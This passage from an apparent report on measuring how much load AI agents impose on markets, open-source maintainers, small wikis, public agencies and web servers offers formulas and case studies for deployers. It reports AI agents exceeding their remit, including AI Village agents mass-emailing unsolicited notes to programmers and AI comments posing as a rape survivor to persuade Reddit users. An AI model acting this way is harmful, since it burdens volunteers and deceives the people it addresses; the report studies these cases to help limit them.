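This disagreement matters in practice because Bonart's argument concerns traders who buy and sell continually, whereas an agent might make one large purchase and then not trade again for months. Bouchaud and colleagues work through a model in which other traders do not detect such an isolated order, and its impact grows roughly with the 3/4 power of its size. At a given participation rate, an order ten times as large would move the price 5.6 times as far, compared with 3.2 times under the square-root law. They say that their firm's data do not seem to show isolated orders departing from the square-root law, but that they need to re-examine the question.

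### The same order in two markets

The effect of a 10,000-dollar order depends on the market. The table uses the formula to compare that effect in two invented markets, with c set to 0.84, the Tokyo average.

| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Daily volume (V) | 1 billion dollars | 200,000 dollars |
| Daily volatility (σ) | 2% | 8% |
| Order as a share of daily volume (Q/V) | 0.001% | 5% |
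| √(Q/V) | 0.0032 | 0.224 |
| Price impact (I) | about 0.005% | about 1.5% |

The order moves the small market almost 300 times as far. Volume accounts for most of the difference: the large market trades 5,000 times as much, and the square root of 5,000 is about 71. The small market's volatility, four times as high, accounts for the rest. A fixed limit of 10,000 dollars would allow the order in both. (A later step turns the formula round to find the largest order that stays within a tolerance.)

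The figure for the small market is much less certain. The Tokyo survey covered only liquid stocks, so applying its average to a thin market is an extrapolation. The impact would be 0.6% with Vasaikar's corrected c of 0.34, and 1.8% with a c of 1. The exponent may also differ, because thin markets often have few market makers. In a simulated order book calibrated to the Tokyo results, it fell from about 0.55 to 0.39 when market makers stopped replenishing the book after trades. An exponent of 0.39, with c still at 0.84, would raise the impact in the small market to 2.1%.

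Daily volume is also hard to estimate in a market that trades a few times a day. If only $50,000 changes hands on the day of the order, the formula gives an impact of 3%. The order would then be 20% of the day's volume, outside the range in which researchers have usually observed the law. Bouchaud and colleagues put the upper end at about 10%.

The law also describes an average over many orders. A price that typically moves by 8% in a day will often rise or fall by far more than 1.5% for other reasons, so a deployer can't see the agent's effect in any single case. To detect an average effect of 1.5% with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), the deployer would need to compare daily price changes for more than 100 similar orders. Measuring over minutes instead of a day would reduce the noise but miss slower reactions.

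The sale of Lobstar Wilde's tokens shows how badly the formula can fail. The holding was about 1% of a day's trading, so the formula would predict an impact of about 9% of daily volatility. Even if the price typically doubled or halved in a day, the predicted fall would be far smaller than the actual one. The formula assumes that the participation rate stays low, but the recipient probably accounted for a large share of the trading during the sale.

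### Automated pools

Many cryptocurrency tokens trade through automated market makers instead of order books. An automated market maker is an algorithm that takes the other side of every trade. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to the economist Robin Hanson, who used such an algorithm to deal with thin liquidity in prediction markets. The survey reports that decentralised cryptocurrency exchanges later switched to automated market makers from order books.

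A common type is a pool that holds two assets and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. The impact of a trade in such a pool follows from arithmetic, so no statistical estimate is necessary. Suppose the pool holds x tokens and y dollars. The price of a token is p = y/x. A buyer adds dollars equal to a fraction f of the pool's dollar reserve, which grows to y(1 + f). To keep the product at xy, the pool must reduce its tokens to x/(1 + f), and it pays out the difference to the buyer. The new price is:

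y(1 + f) ÷ [x/(1 + f)] = p × (1 + f)²

If f is 5%, the price is multiplied by 1.05², a rise of 10.25%. For example, an agent might spend 10,000 dollars in a pool that holds 200,000 dollars and 200,000 tokens. The pool then holds 210,000 dollars and about 190,476 tokens. The agent receives about 9,524 tokens at an average of 1.05 dollars each, and the price for the next buyer rises from 1 dollar to 1.1025 dollars.

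The formula doesn't include volatility or daily volume, so a busy pool is just as sensitive as a quiet one with the same reserves. For small trades the impact is almost linear, at about twice the fraction added, as in Kyle's model and unlike the square-root law. The formula leaves out fees and doesn't apply to some newer pools, which concentrate their reserves around the current price. Reserves can also change just before a trade goes through. Still, an agent can usually read them from the blockchain and calculate its impact before it acts.

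Selling works in reverse. An agent that adds 5% to the token reserve divides the price by 1.1025, a fall of 9.3%. A seller who adds a fraction f to the reserve receives 1/(1 + f) of the tokens' paper value. Somebody who sells as many tokens as the pool holds gets half the paper value, and the price falls by 75%. The person who sold Lobstar Wilde's tokens got 9% to 16% of their paper value. If the whole sale had gone through one pool of this type and nobody else had traded, the seller would have added between five and ten times as many tokens as the pool held at the start.

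### After trading stops

The formulas so far give the size of the disturbance when the order is complete. A market's fragility also depends on how much of that disturbance remains afterwards.

Bouchaud and colleagues report that in stock markets, an order's impact grows while the order is being filled, peaks near the end and then declines, leaving the price between its starting point and its peak. For orders that carry no information, the remaining impact is close to zero, though they also cite work that disagrees. A faulty agent's order would normally carry no information, so the price move it causes in a liquid market should mostly reverse.

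An older theory predicts a larger permanent effect. Farmer, Gerig and colleagues assumed that the price settles at the average price paid during the order, so that the people who traded against it break even. When impact grows with the square root of the amount traded so far, that average lies two thirds of the way from the starting price to the peak. In the small market, where the peak impact is 1.5%, the permanent impact would then be 1%. The Tokyo survey's results contradict this theory's prediction about the exponent, which weakens the case for the theory but doesn't settle how far prices recover.

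For an agent that trades every day, how fast an order's effect on the market fades matters as much as how much of it fades. If the agent starts a new order before the effect of the last one has faded, the effects add up. A deployer who is unsure how fast a market recovers can assume that it doesn't recover within the period the tolerance covers.

### Price shifts that last in prediction markets

The best evidence on recovery in small markets comes from an experiment on Manifold, a prediction market website where users bet on future events. A "yes" share pays out if the event happens, and its price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group, bought enough "no" shares to lower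 it by 5 points in the second, and left the third alone. Because they chose the direction at random, their trades contained no information about the events, and comparing the groups avoids the baseline problem.

Moving these prices cost very little. Under Manifold's version of the constant-product rule, a pool with n "no" shares and y "yes" shares sets the price of "yes" at n/(n + y). In a pool with 1,000 of each, a trader can raise the price from 50% to 55% by spending about 106 mana, Manifold's currency. That amount was worth about a dollar at the time. Moving the price from 90% to 95% in a pool with the same product of n and y would cost about 13 times as much, because the pool has fewer "yes" shares left as the price nears 100%. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets where a 5-point move cost more than 200 mana, or 2 dollars.

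The first two groups differed by about 10 percentage points right after the trades, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. So more than half of the shift from a bet of at most two dollars remained after two months, even though automated trading programs, which search for mispriced markets, did a large share of the trading on Manifold.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence with a model in which traders learn from the price. When a bet raises the price, some traders think it is too high and bet against it, which pushes it back down. Others take the higher price as evidence that the event is more likely and revise their estimates. In a simulation with 11 traders who did not learn from the price, about 40% of the shift disappeared, but none of it did when traders relied on the price completely. With more traders, the price recovered further and faster because they had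 more money in total to bet against the change.

The experiment's results fit the model's predictions about which markets would resist. The table shows the share of the original 10-point gap that had disappeared after a week. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the characteristic had no effect.

| Market characteristic | Recovery in markets with more of it | Recovery in markets with less of it | p-value |
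|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the last 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% (on the site) | 23% (not on the site) | 0.10 |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

Each difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence for any single characteristic is modest. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these characteristics at random, so popular questions may have recovered faster for reasons other than their popularity. Recent trading separated the groups more clearly than total volume did, so a deployer estimating how quickly a market will correct a mistake should probably check the previous day's trading before total volume.

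Because mana could not be converted back into dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for cash. They moved prices by 4 points for an average of $15.72. Prices again recovered only partly during the six days for which they had data on all the markets. Among markets with trading in the previous 24 hours, the recovery was 43%, close to the 51% in the mana markets.

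These results may understate the problem in the smallest markets, because the main experiment excluded any with fewer than 10 traders. They also don't show that large markets always recover better. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a shift of a given size to last longer in a very high-value market, since other traders would need more money to reverse it and might take an expensive bet more seriously. But an agent would need far more money to cause the shift.

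Racetrack betting gave a very different result. In an experiment that the economist Colin Camerer published in 1998, the effect of random bets on horses seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and regular racegoers may agree more closely on a horse's chances than Manifold users do on a war or an election. Prices seem to recover faster when traders can judge the right price themselves and don't need to infer it from the market.

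### Estimating impact in thin prediction markets

Larger prediction markets, such as Polymarket and Kalshi, use order books. Recent work on Polymarket suggests that a deployer can't reliably estimate Kyle's lambda in these markets from how much the price moved for each dollar of net buying in past trades.

To calculate net buying, a researcher has to know whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) compared trade directions inferred from Polymarket's data feed with those recorded on the blockchain. Switching between them reversed the sign of lambda in 60% of the comparable markets in one week and 43% in another. A deployer with the wrong sign would conclude that buying lowers the price. These markets came from a panel of the top 100, so the problem affects prominent markets too.

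*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found mostly negative estimates of lambda throughout 2022 to 2026. It suggests that this happens because prices converge on 0 or 1 as an event approaches and dealers accept worse prices in anticipation of the final payout, which disrupts the usual link between buying and rising prices. *Fill-Side Behavioral Concentration on Polymarket* (2026) adds that raw estimates can be unstable in thin markets with bounded prices, and advises against treating even trimmed estimates as stable properties of the market.

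In such a market, the deployer can estimate immediate impact better from the order book just before the agent trades. If the book shows that 300 dollars would raise the price from 40% to 45%, the deployer can tell without a model that a 300-dollar order is large. The book doesn't show whether the price will recover, however, and the Manifold results are a reason to assume that much of the shift will remain weeks later.

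## Measuring how much a community can absorb

Before an agent trades, it can read the order book to see roughly how much the market will absorb, but communities have no equivalent record. When an agent sends code to an open-source project, edits a wiki or emails a public agency, somebody has to read the result, and that person's time is limited. A deployer therefore has to estimate how much the community can read and how much of that capacity its members already use.

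### The queue formula

The simplest model in queueing theory treats all the reviewers as one counter that handles one submission at a time:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of submissions the reviewers could finish in a week if they never ran out of work. Arrivals are the number of submissions that come in during an average week. The answer is the time in weeks, covering both the wait and the review. A second formula, Little's law, multiplies arrivals by this time to give the average number of submissions waiting or under review. The table applies both formulas to an invented project that can complete 10 reviews a week.

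| Arrivals per week | Average time in the system | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |

If a project can review 10 submissions a week and already gets 8, an agent that adds 1.5 more quadruples everyone's average wait, although it supplies only 16% of the total. In a project that can review 1,000 a week and gets 800, the same agent lengthens the wait by less than 1%. Size alone doesn't protect the larger project. If it already got 999 submissions a week, it would have room for only one more, the same as the small project would if it got 9. The agent would then push either project past what its reviewers can handle, and the backlog would grow every week, so the wait would never settle around an average.

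The formula assumes that submissions arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (most are short and a few are long), and that nobody gives up waiting. Real submissions often come in bursts, which lengthen the wait. The formula also describes a long-run average, which a queue close to capacity can take years to reach. A deployer who watches such a queue for a month may wrongly conclude that the agent does no harm.

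The assumption that nobody gives up matters most for volunteers. Customers who lose patience shorten an ordinary queue, but in a volunteer project the reviewers can leave too, which reduces capacity. Suppose the project with 8 arrivals a week loses a reviewer who handled 1.5 submissions a week. The wait rises from half a week to two weeks, just as if an agent had added 1.5 submissions a week. If the longer queue then drives out a second such reviewer, capacity drops to 7 and the backlog grows by one submission a week. Some contributors will also stop submitting, perhaps the ones the project most wants to keep, since someone who spent a weekend on a fix has more reason to resent a ten-week wait than someone whose agent wrote it in a minute.

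### What to measure before an agent posts

On GitHub, the largest website for hosting open-source code, outsiders propose changes through pull requests. A maintainer reviews each one and merges it into the project's code or closes it. GitHub and most wikis keep public records of who reviewed what and when, so a deployer can estimate much of the following without asking anyone.

| Quantity | How to estimate it | What can mislead |
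|---|---|---|
| Active members | Count the people who reviewed or corrected something in the last three months. | Registered members and readers can outnumber reviewers by thousands to one. |
| Reviewer hours | Ask the reviewers, or count the reviews they finish in their busiest weeks. | Reviewers who have no backlog may be able to do more than the record shows. |
| Normal daily volume | Average the submissions over several months. | A release or a news story can inflate a single week. |
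| Backlog | Count open submissions and check whether the number is rising. | Reviewers can shrink a backlog by closing or merging work unread. |
| The agent's share | Divide the agent's submissions by all submissions. | Other agents may be posting under people's names. |

A community's review capacity is its reviewers' available hours divided by the time each review takes. If four maintainers each have five hours a week and a review takes two hours, they can do 10 reviews a week. But the time per review varies with what the agent sends, and ten large pull requests are a bigger load than ten small fixes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, found that pull requests from Anthropic's Claude Code were about eight times the median size of the other groups' and waited longer for a first review.

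Reviews may also take more effort in a larger project. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 projects. The odds that a reviewer pointed to existing code outside the proposed change rose by 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files. The pattern was similar for human pull requests. A project with ten times the reviewers may therefore have somewhat less than ten times the review capacity.

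A backlog can be short because reviewers have stopped reading the changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) studied projects that sometimes merge changes without review. These projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of agents' bug fixes without review, compared with 8% to 14% of human changes, depending on the type. The difference between tests and bug fixes suggests that maintainers sensibly skip review where the risk is lower, but a deployer who looked only at waiting times would mistake the skipped reviews for spare capacity.

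### AI-written pull requests

Most of the evidence from open source mixes AI agents with people who use AI tools, because maintainers usually can't tell which they are dealing with. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects and found 1,786 pull requests whose titles or labels marked them as "slop" (low-quality AI output) or something similar. The number opened each month rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed at about that level through July. Only 14% of the submitters disclosed using AI.

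The load was very uneven. The flagged pull requests came from 76 of the 10,000 projects, and two of those, the AI library transformers and the Python package click, accounted for 42%. The median affected project had between four and five. These counts are a lower limit, since many maintainers close a bad submission without labelling it. The sample also left out small and obscure projects, where five bad pull requests might take up all of a sole maintainer's free time for a month.

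Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for effects on whole projects. They used data from 294 widely used projects, with more than 2 million pull requests and issues (bug reports and other requests), to estimate how 2025 would have gone if earlier trends had continued. The number of pull requests rose and the share merged fell. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18.18% lower than the estimate. This method can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in 2025, although the timing matches maintainers' accounts in blogs and on mailing lists.

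Some of those accounts describe reviewers giving up. On a mailing list for open-source mentors, one wrote that several groups within the Python community were taking the year off because of burnout. Another mentor had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. Afroz and colleagues warn that such defences also reduce later capacity, because future maintainers start as first-time contributors.

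*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reviewed documents about agents' contributions from companies, maintainers and others, and found that review capacity was the problem mentioned most often. It quotes the maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, who wrote that agents had removed a "natural effort-based backpressure". Writing a plausible change used to take long enough to limit how many anyone could send, so projects did not need a cap.

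### How reports overloaded curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its security team has seven members, according to slides by its founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026). For six years the project paid a bounty to people who reported real security flaws. In 2025 it received a large number of AI-written reports, and the share of reports that were valid fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, according to Afroz and colleagues. According to LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg first required people to declare their use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

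The overload got worse even after the bad reports stopped. By April, the project was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use. On one day in May, 18 reports arrived, as many as the project had received over two months two years earlier, according to his weekly email of May 18, 2026. Four days later, the team had assessed most of them.

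A good report takes more of the team's time than a worthless one, because somebody has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that this work filled almost all his days, that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and that he might soon have to cut them. In an email on June 5, 2026, he apologised to curl's mailing list because the security reports had kept him from reviewing ordinary code changes.

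In July curl accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg reported in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the project's other queues grew that month, because the maintainers were also taking time off, but returned to normal soon afterwards. He saw virtually no downsides for the people involved, though it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. The break did not end the overload. From October 26 the project moved reports of low and medium severity to its public issue tracker, partly so that outsiders could help with them. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts, Stenberg called the change a survival strategy and conceded that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw.

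curl's experience counts against the idea that an agent needs no cap if its work is good enough. Better reports are worth more to the project, but they still use the same seven people's hours. Most of these reports came from people using AI rather than from agents acting alone, so an agent that filed reports without a person's involvement could presumably add to the load even faster.

### GitHub's cap on open pull requests

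Before 2026, projects had few ways to set their own limits. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) examined several projects' AI policies and five regulatory frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act. None contained a rate limit, a waiting period or a cap on volume to protect reviewers.

GitHub has since given projects some ways to limit contributions. In February 2026, it let them turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*). In June, it added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. An agent's pull requests count towards the cap of the person who runs it, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and drafts do not count. At the end of June, GitHub also let projects restrict issue creation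 to collaborators.

Although the cap is a fixed number, it adjusts to the speed of review. By Little's law, somebody who always has the maximum number open can submit at a rate of:

submissions per week = cap / average time in the system

If an agent can have only two pull requests open at once and each waits half a week for review, it can submit four a week. If the wait grows to 10 weeks, it can submit only one every five weeks. The agent slows down as the queue lengthens, and nobody has to measure the reviewers' hours. Developers of GRASS, a mapping program, discussed a cap of two or three in the mailing-list thread *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (Choinière, 2026).

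But the cap applies to each person, so it doesn't limit the total. The 1,786 pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found came from 1,074 authors, and the median author had opened just one, so a cap of two would have stopped few of them. GitHub's cap also applies only within a single project, and the company says it is still exploring controls for people who send pull requests to hundreds of projects at once.

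Some developers object to the stricter settings. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) quotes one who called the February change "anti-OSS", meaning hostile to open-source software, because it keeps newcomers out. Others replied that maintainers have always been free to refuse contributions. A cap on open pull requests is milder than blocking all newcomers, because a newcomer with one good fix can still submit it.

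### Contributions that maintainers welcomed

Maintainers accept a lot of work from agents. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed 567 pull requests that developers produced with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and more than half of the merged ones needed no changes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that agents' pull requests in popular projects contained warning signs of security problems no more often than human ones did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of project policies in which 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

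Much of the contrast with the slop figures is probably due to who submits the work. Farrag notes that many agent pull requests come from the accounts of developers who often work in the project. Those developers know what the project needs and can answer questions about the change. When a pull request comes from an unknown account, the maintainer can't rely on either and has to judge from the code alone whether it is worth reading.

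curl has benefited from AI too. In autumn 2025 the team worked through 809 possible problems that two AI security tools had found and fixed the roughly 15% that proved real, as Stenberg's email of October 17, 2025 reports. The team kept working with the people behind the tools. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. curl then enrolled in the scanning programme, and in November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes filing them one at a time over several days "to soften the impact" on the team. Five turned out to be vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs.

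In this case, curl had asked for the reports, and a maintainer controlled how fast they reached the other maintainers. The load was still heavy for the value. When Stenberg wrote, 11 of the bugs were waiting, and he was considering whether to stay in the programme. Even after an invitation, a deployer should ask the maintainers how fast they want the work to arrive.

### Small wikis with almost no reviewers

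A small-language edition of Wikipedia may have only one reviewer who knows the language, or none. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders ever contributed to its edition. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic, became the edition's administrator, he began by deleting almost everything. Much of the text seemed to be machine translation that people had pasted in, including an article that gave Canada's population as 41.

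A discussion of the Wikipedia edition's future eventually concluded that it should close, because it had no real community and bad text could harm the language. Any usable articles would move to the Incubator, where volunteers develop new language editions. Machine translation was only part of the reason. The edition had also never attracted enough speakers, so the bad translations stayed up for lack of reviewers.

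Other editions have similar problems. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-made text in the edition written in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada.

People using translation tools wrote these articles, but an agent could produce them much faster. Review capacity is close to zero, so almost any steady flow of text exceeds it. Counting speakers or readers would not reveal this. Recovery is also slow because developers train translation software on Wikipedia text, so errors can reappear in later translations. A wiki with no active reviewer who knows the language therefore belongs in the smallest size class, and an agent should not add text there unless a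 speaker agrees to check it.

### Public comments and unsolicited email

Public agencies must often consider the comments that people send them. In 2025 Southern California's air-quality agency proposed phasing out gas-powered appliances and received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The agency's board rejected the proposal. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that the Los Angeles Times said AI had generated the comments, but that CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI in the campaign. According to Government Technology, he told a trade magazine that his staff had contacted more than half a million people. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors in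 March 2026 to investigate.

The flood of comments is certain, but AI's role in it is disputed. Either way, the comments cause the agency two problems. Staff have to read them, which the queue formula covers. The board also treats the number of comments as a sign of what the public thinks, so 20,000 comments that don't come from 20,000 people mislead the board even if the staff read every one. An agent that comments on a proposal should therefore send at most one comment for each person who has asked it to.

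Email to individuals is a clearer case of agents acting on their own. In AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage, several AI agents use computers for hours a day to pursue open-ended goals. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness, and an agent emailed a thank-you note to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Pike was furious, and Willison traced the email back to the project. According to AI Village, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents took the goal to mean sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers. After complaints, they switched to building a platform where people could opt in.

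Even a cap of one email per recipient would not help much, because the burden comes from many senders who each reason that one message is harmless. Well-known people are the most exposed. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published two emails from agents, one of which had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Deployers cannot see how full a stranger's inbox is, so requiring consent before an agent writes to anyone is safer than guessing at a tolerable number of messages.

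### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia has regulated automated editing for about two decades. Its bots are mostly simple programs that do one repetitive job, such as fixing links. Under the bot policy, the operator applies for approval and states what the bot will do, whether a person assists it, when it runs and how fast it edits. The bot then usually runs a trial, in which volunteers inspect a limited number of its edits before deciding whether to approve it. Operators must edit at a conservative speed. Except on trivial or urgent tasks, approved bots must also work slowly enough for people to review their edits when necessary.

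Related wikis with similar rules set a rate of about one edit every five seconds for bot work that isn't urgent. Bots that revert vandalism may edit faster. Bots without official bot status should edit more slowly, because their edits clutter the lists volunteers use to watch for changes.

The five-second interval between edits allows 17,280 edits a day, whatever the size of the wiki. At one minute per edit, checking a day's edits would take 288 hours, which a community of thousands could manage but one administrator could not. The requirement that people be able to review the edits does scale with the community, since fewer volunteers can review fewer edits, but it leaves the operator and the approvers to work out how many edits that allows.

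For AI agents, the approval procedure is probably a better model than the number. It requires the deployer to state the rate in advance, and the trial shows how long people need to check the work. Fifty good edits can be enough to trust a bot that makes the same correction 10,000 times, because the rest will look much the same. An agent based on a language model calls for more caution, because it writes something new each time, so a good trial is weaker evidence of what it will do later.

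### Persuasion

A community can be harmed in ways that reviewers' hours do not measure. Researchers at the University of Zurich showed this in an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary users. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For others, the researchers used a language model to guess the poster's age, gender and politics from earlier posts and tailor the argument to them.

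In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. They dropped their plans to publish after the moderators made the experiment public and members protested, so the result never went through peer review. The researchers also said they had checked each comment before posting it, so the system was not strictly an agent, though an agent could do the same without the check.

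The comments averaged about 14 a day. A cap of one AI message for every 50 from members would allow that many in a forum that gets 700 comments a day, and a forum of this size very probably does. The comments added little to the moderators' work, and no backlog formed. They harmed people who believed they were talking to a person with first-hand experience, and that harm would have been just as real in a forum of any size. Only a rule about disclosure or consent addresses it, and such a rule is hard to enforce. The forum already banned undisclosed AI comments, but its moderators learnt of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

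## Measuring what a shared resource can bear

When an agent fetches a web page, the request uses some of the server's processing time and bandwidth, the amount of data its connection can carry per second. A server that slows down under load usually recovers soon after the requests stop. Other shared resources are stocks, such as the water in a reservoir, the fish in a lake or a prepaid allowance of calls to an online service. A stock stays low until something refills it, and a fish population that falls far enough may never recover. The deployer needs to know how much spare capacity a server has at each moment, or how large a stock is and how fast it refills.

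### The load from AI crawlers

Most of the evidence on servers concerns crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically in large numbers, often to collect training data for AI models. Most crawlers are simple programs and not AI agents, but a request puts the same load on the server whether a crawler or an agent sends it.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published the most detailed figures. Downloads of images, videos and similar files used 50% more bandwidth in early 2025 than in January 2024, mainly because of bots, according to IET's *AI scraper bots putting costly strain on Wikimedia infrastructure*. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides, attributes 35% of page views to bots but 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. Per page view, bots cause about 3.4 times as much of that traffic as people do. This is because people mostly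 request popular pages, which Wikimedia copies to caches close to readers, while crawlers visit every page, including obscure ones that only the main data centres hold. A deployer who only counts requests will underestimate the load from an agent that reads rarely visited pages.

Steady bot traffic also uses up the spare capacity a site keeps for surges. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a 90-minute video of one of his debates that Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reprinted a post in which the Wikimedia Foundation warned that it now had less capacity for such events. One reader replied that the foundation's own failings were partly to blame. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) records that in March 2026 the foundation announced request limits for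 programs across all its sites because the automated load was still unsustainable.

Smaller institutions have fewer servers and staff. In 2025, the GLAM-E Lab, a research group at the University of Exeter and New York University, surveyed galleries, libraries, archives and museums with online collections, from national archives to local museums, about their experience with bots. Of the 43 that responded, 39 had seen traffic rise over the past year, and 27 of those had identified AI bots as the cause, according to NISO's *AI Training Bots and Cultural Heritage* (2025). Institutions with a bot problem had more reason to answer, so the figures show that the problem is widespread but not what share of all museums has it.

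Academic repositories, which store research papers for free public access, reported even more trouble. The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members in April 2025 and received 66 responses, according to Knowledgespeak's *COAR survey highlights disruption caused by AI bots in open repositories*. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory reports that more than 90% of respondents had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week, and that some sites slowed down or failed completely. This sample probably overstates the problem too, because COAR (2025) described bots causing outages in its call for responses.

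The Pratt Institute reports that disguised bots sent nearly a million requests a day, an average of more than 11 a second, to a small database site run by its Semantic Lab.

The load has kept growing in 2026. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, cites data from the company 51Degrees showing that visits from AI bots rose by more than 60% in twelve months. Hale (2026), in *New report claims bot traffic is growing 6.5 times faster*, compares AI traffic with human traffic, and Montti (2026), in *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?*, reports a 300% increase in automated traffic overall. The figures differ widely, presumably because each company counts different bots on different sites. They are also averages, so they are of little use in judging how much traffic any one museum's server can take.

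### Estimating a server's spare capacity

An outsider can't look up a server's capacity or reliably infer it from the type of institution. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025), a GLAM-E Lab report, notes that online collections have no standard design and that bots affect them unevenly. But an agent can measure how long the server takes to respond. The queue formula for reviewers is also a rough model of a server, and it gives the spare capacity as 1 divided by the average response time. If responses take 0.2 seconds on average, the server has room for about 5 more requests a second.

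Real servers handle many requests at once, some pages take more work than others, and the network adds some of the delay. The exact number is therefore unreliable, but response time is still a useful signal because responses slow noticeably well before the server fails. The deployer can compare the current response time with the response time at a quiet hour and treat an increase as a warning.

### Raising and cutting the rate by feedback

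An agent that reacts to such warnings doesn't need to know the server's capacity in advance. The best-known method is additive increase and multiplicative decrease, which Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain analysed for computer networks in 1989. The sender keeps adding a fixed amount to its rate until the network becomes congested, then multiplies the rate by a fraction, such as one half. TCP, the protocol behind much of the internet's traffic, has long used versions of this rule.

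Suppose an agent starts at 1 request a second and adds 1 more every second while responses are fast. The server slows down above 20 requests a second. After 20 seconds the agent reaches 21, detects the slowdown and halves its rate to 10.5. It then climbs to 20.5 and halves again, and as this cycle repeats it averages about 15 requests a second, or three quarters of the capacity. If other visitors start sending 12 requests a second, the server slows down when the agent passes 8, so the agent lowers its rate without anyone changing a setting.

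Chiu and Jain also showed why the rate should increase by a fixed amount but decrease by a fixed proportion. In the table, two agents share the same server, and one starts at seven times the other's rate.

| Moment | Agent A (requests a second) | Agent B (requests a second) | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| First slowdown | 5 | 17 | 22 | 12 |
| After halving | 2.5 | 8.5 | 11 | 6 |
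| Second slowdown | 7.5 | 13.5 | 21 | 6 |
| After halving | 3.75 | 6.75 | 10.5 | 3 |
| Third slowdown | 8.75 | 11.75 | 20.5 | 3 |

Adding the same amount to both agents' rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, and halving both rates halves it, so the agents approach equal shares. If both agents subtracted a fixed amount instead of halving, the gap would never close.

The method slows the site for everyone else, since the agent keeps raising its rate until it causes a slowdown. An agent can limit the slowdown by reacting sooner. In the queue formula, an idle server with a capacity of 20 requests a second responds in 0.05 seconds. An agent that backs off when responses take 50% longer than that would stop raising its rate at about 7 requests a second, a third of the capacity.

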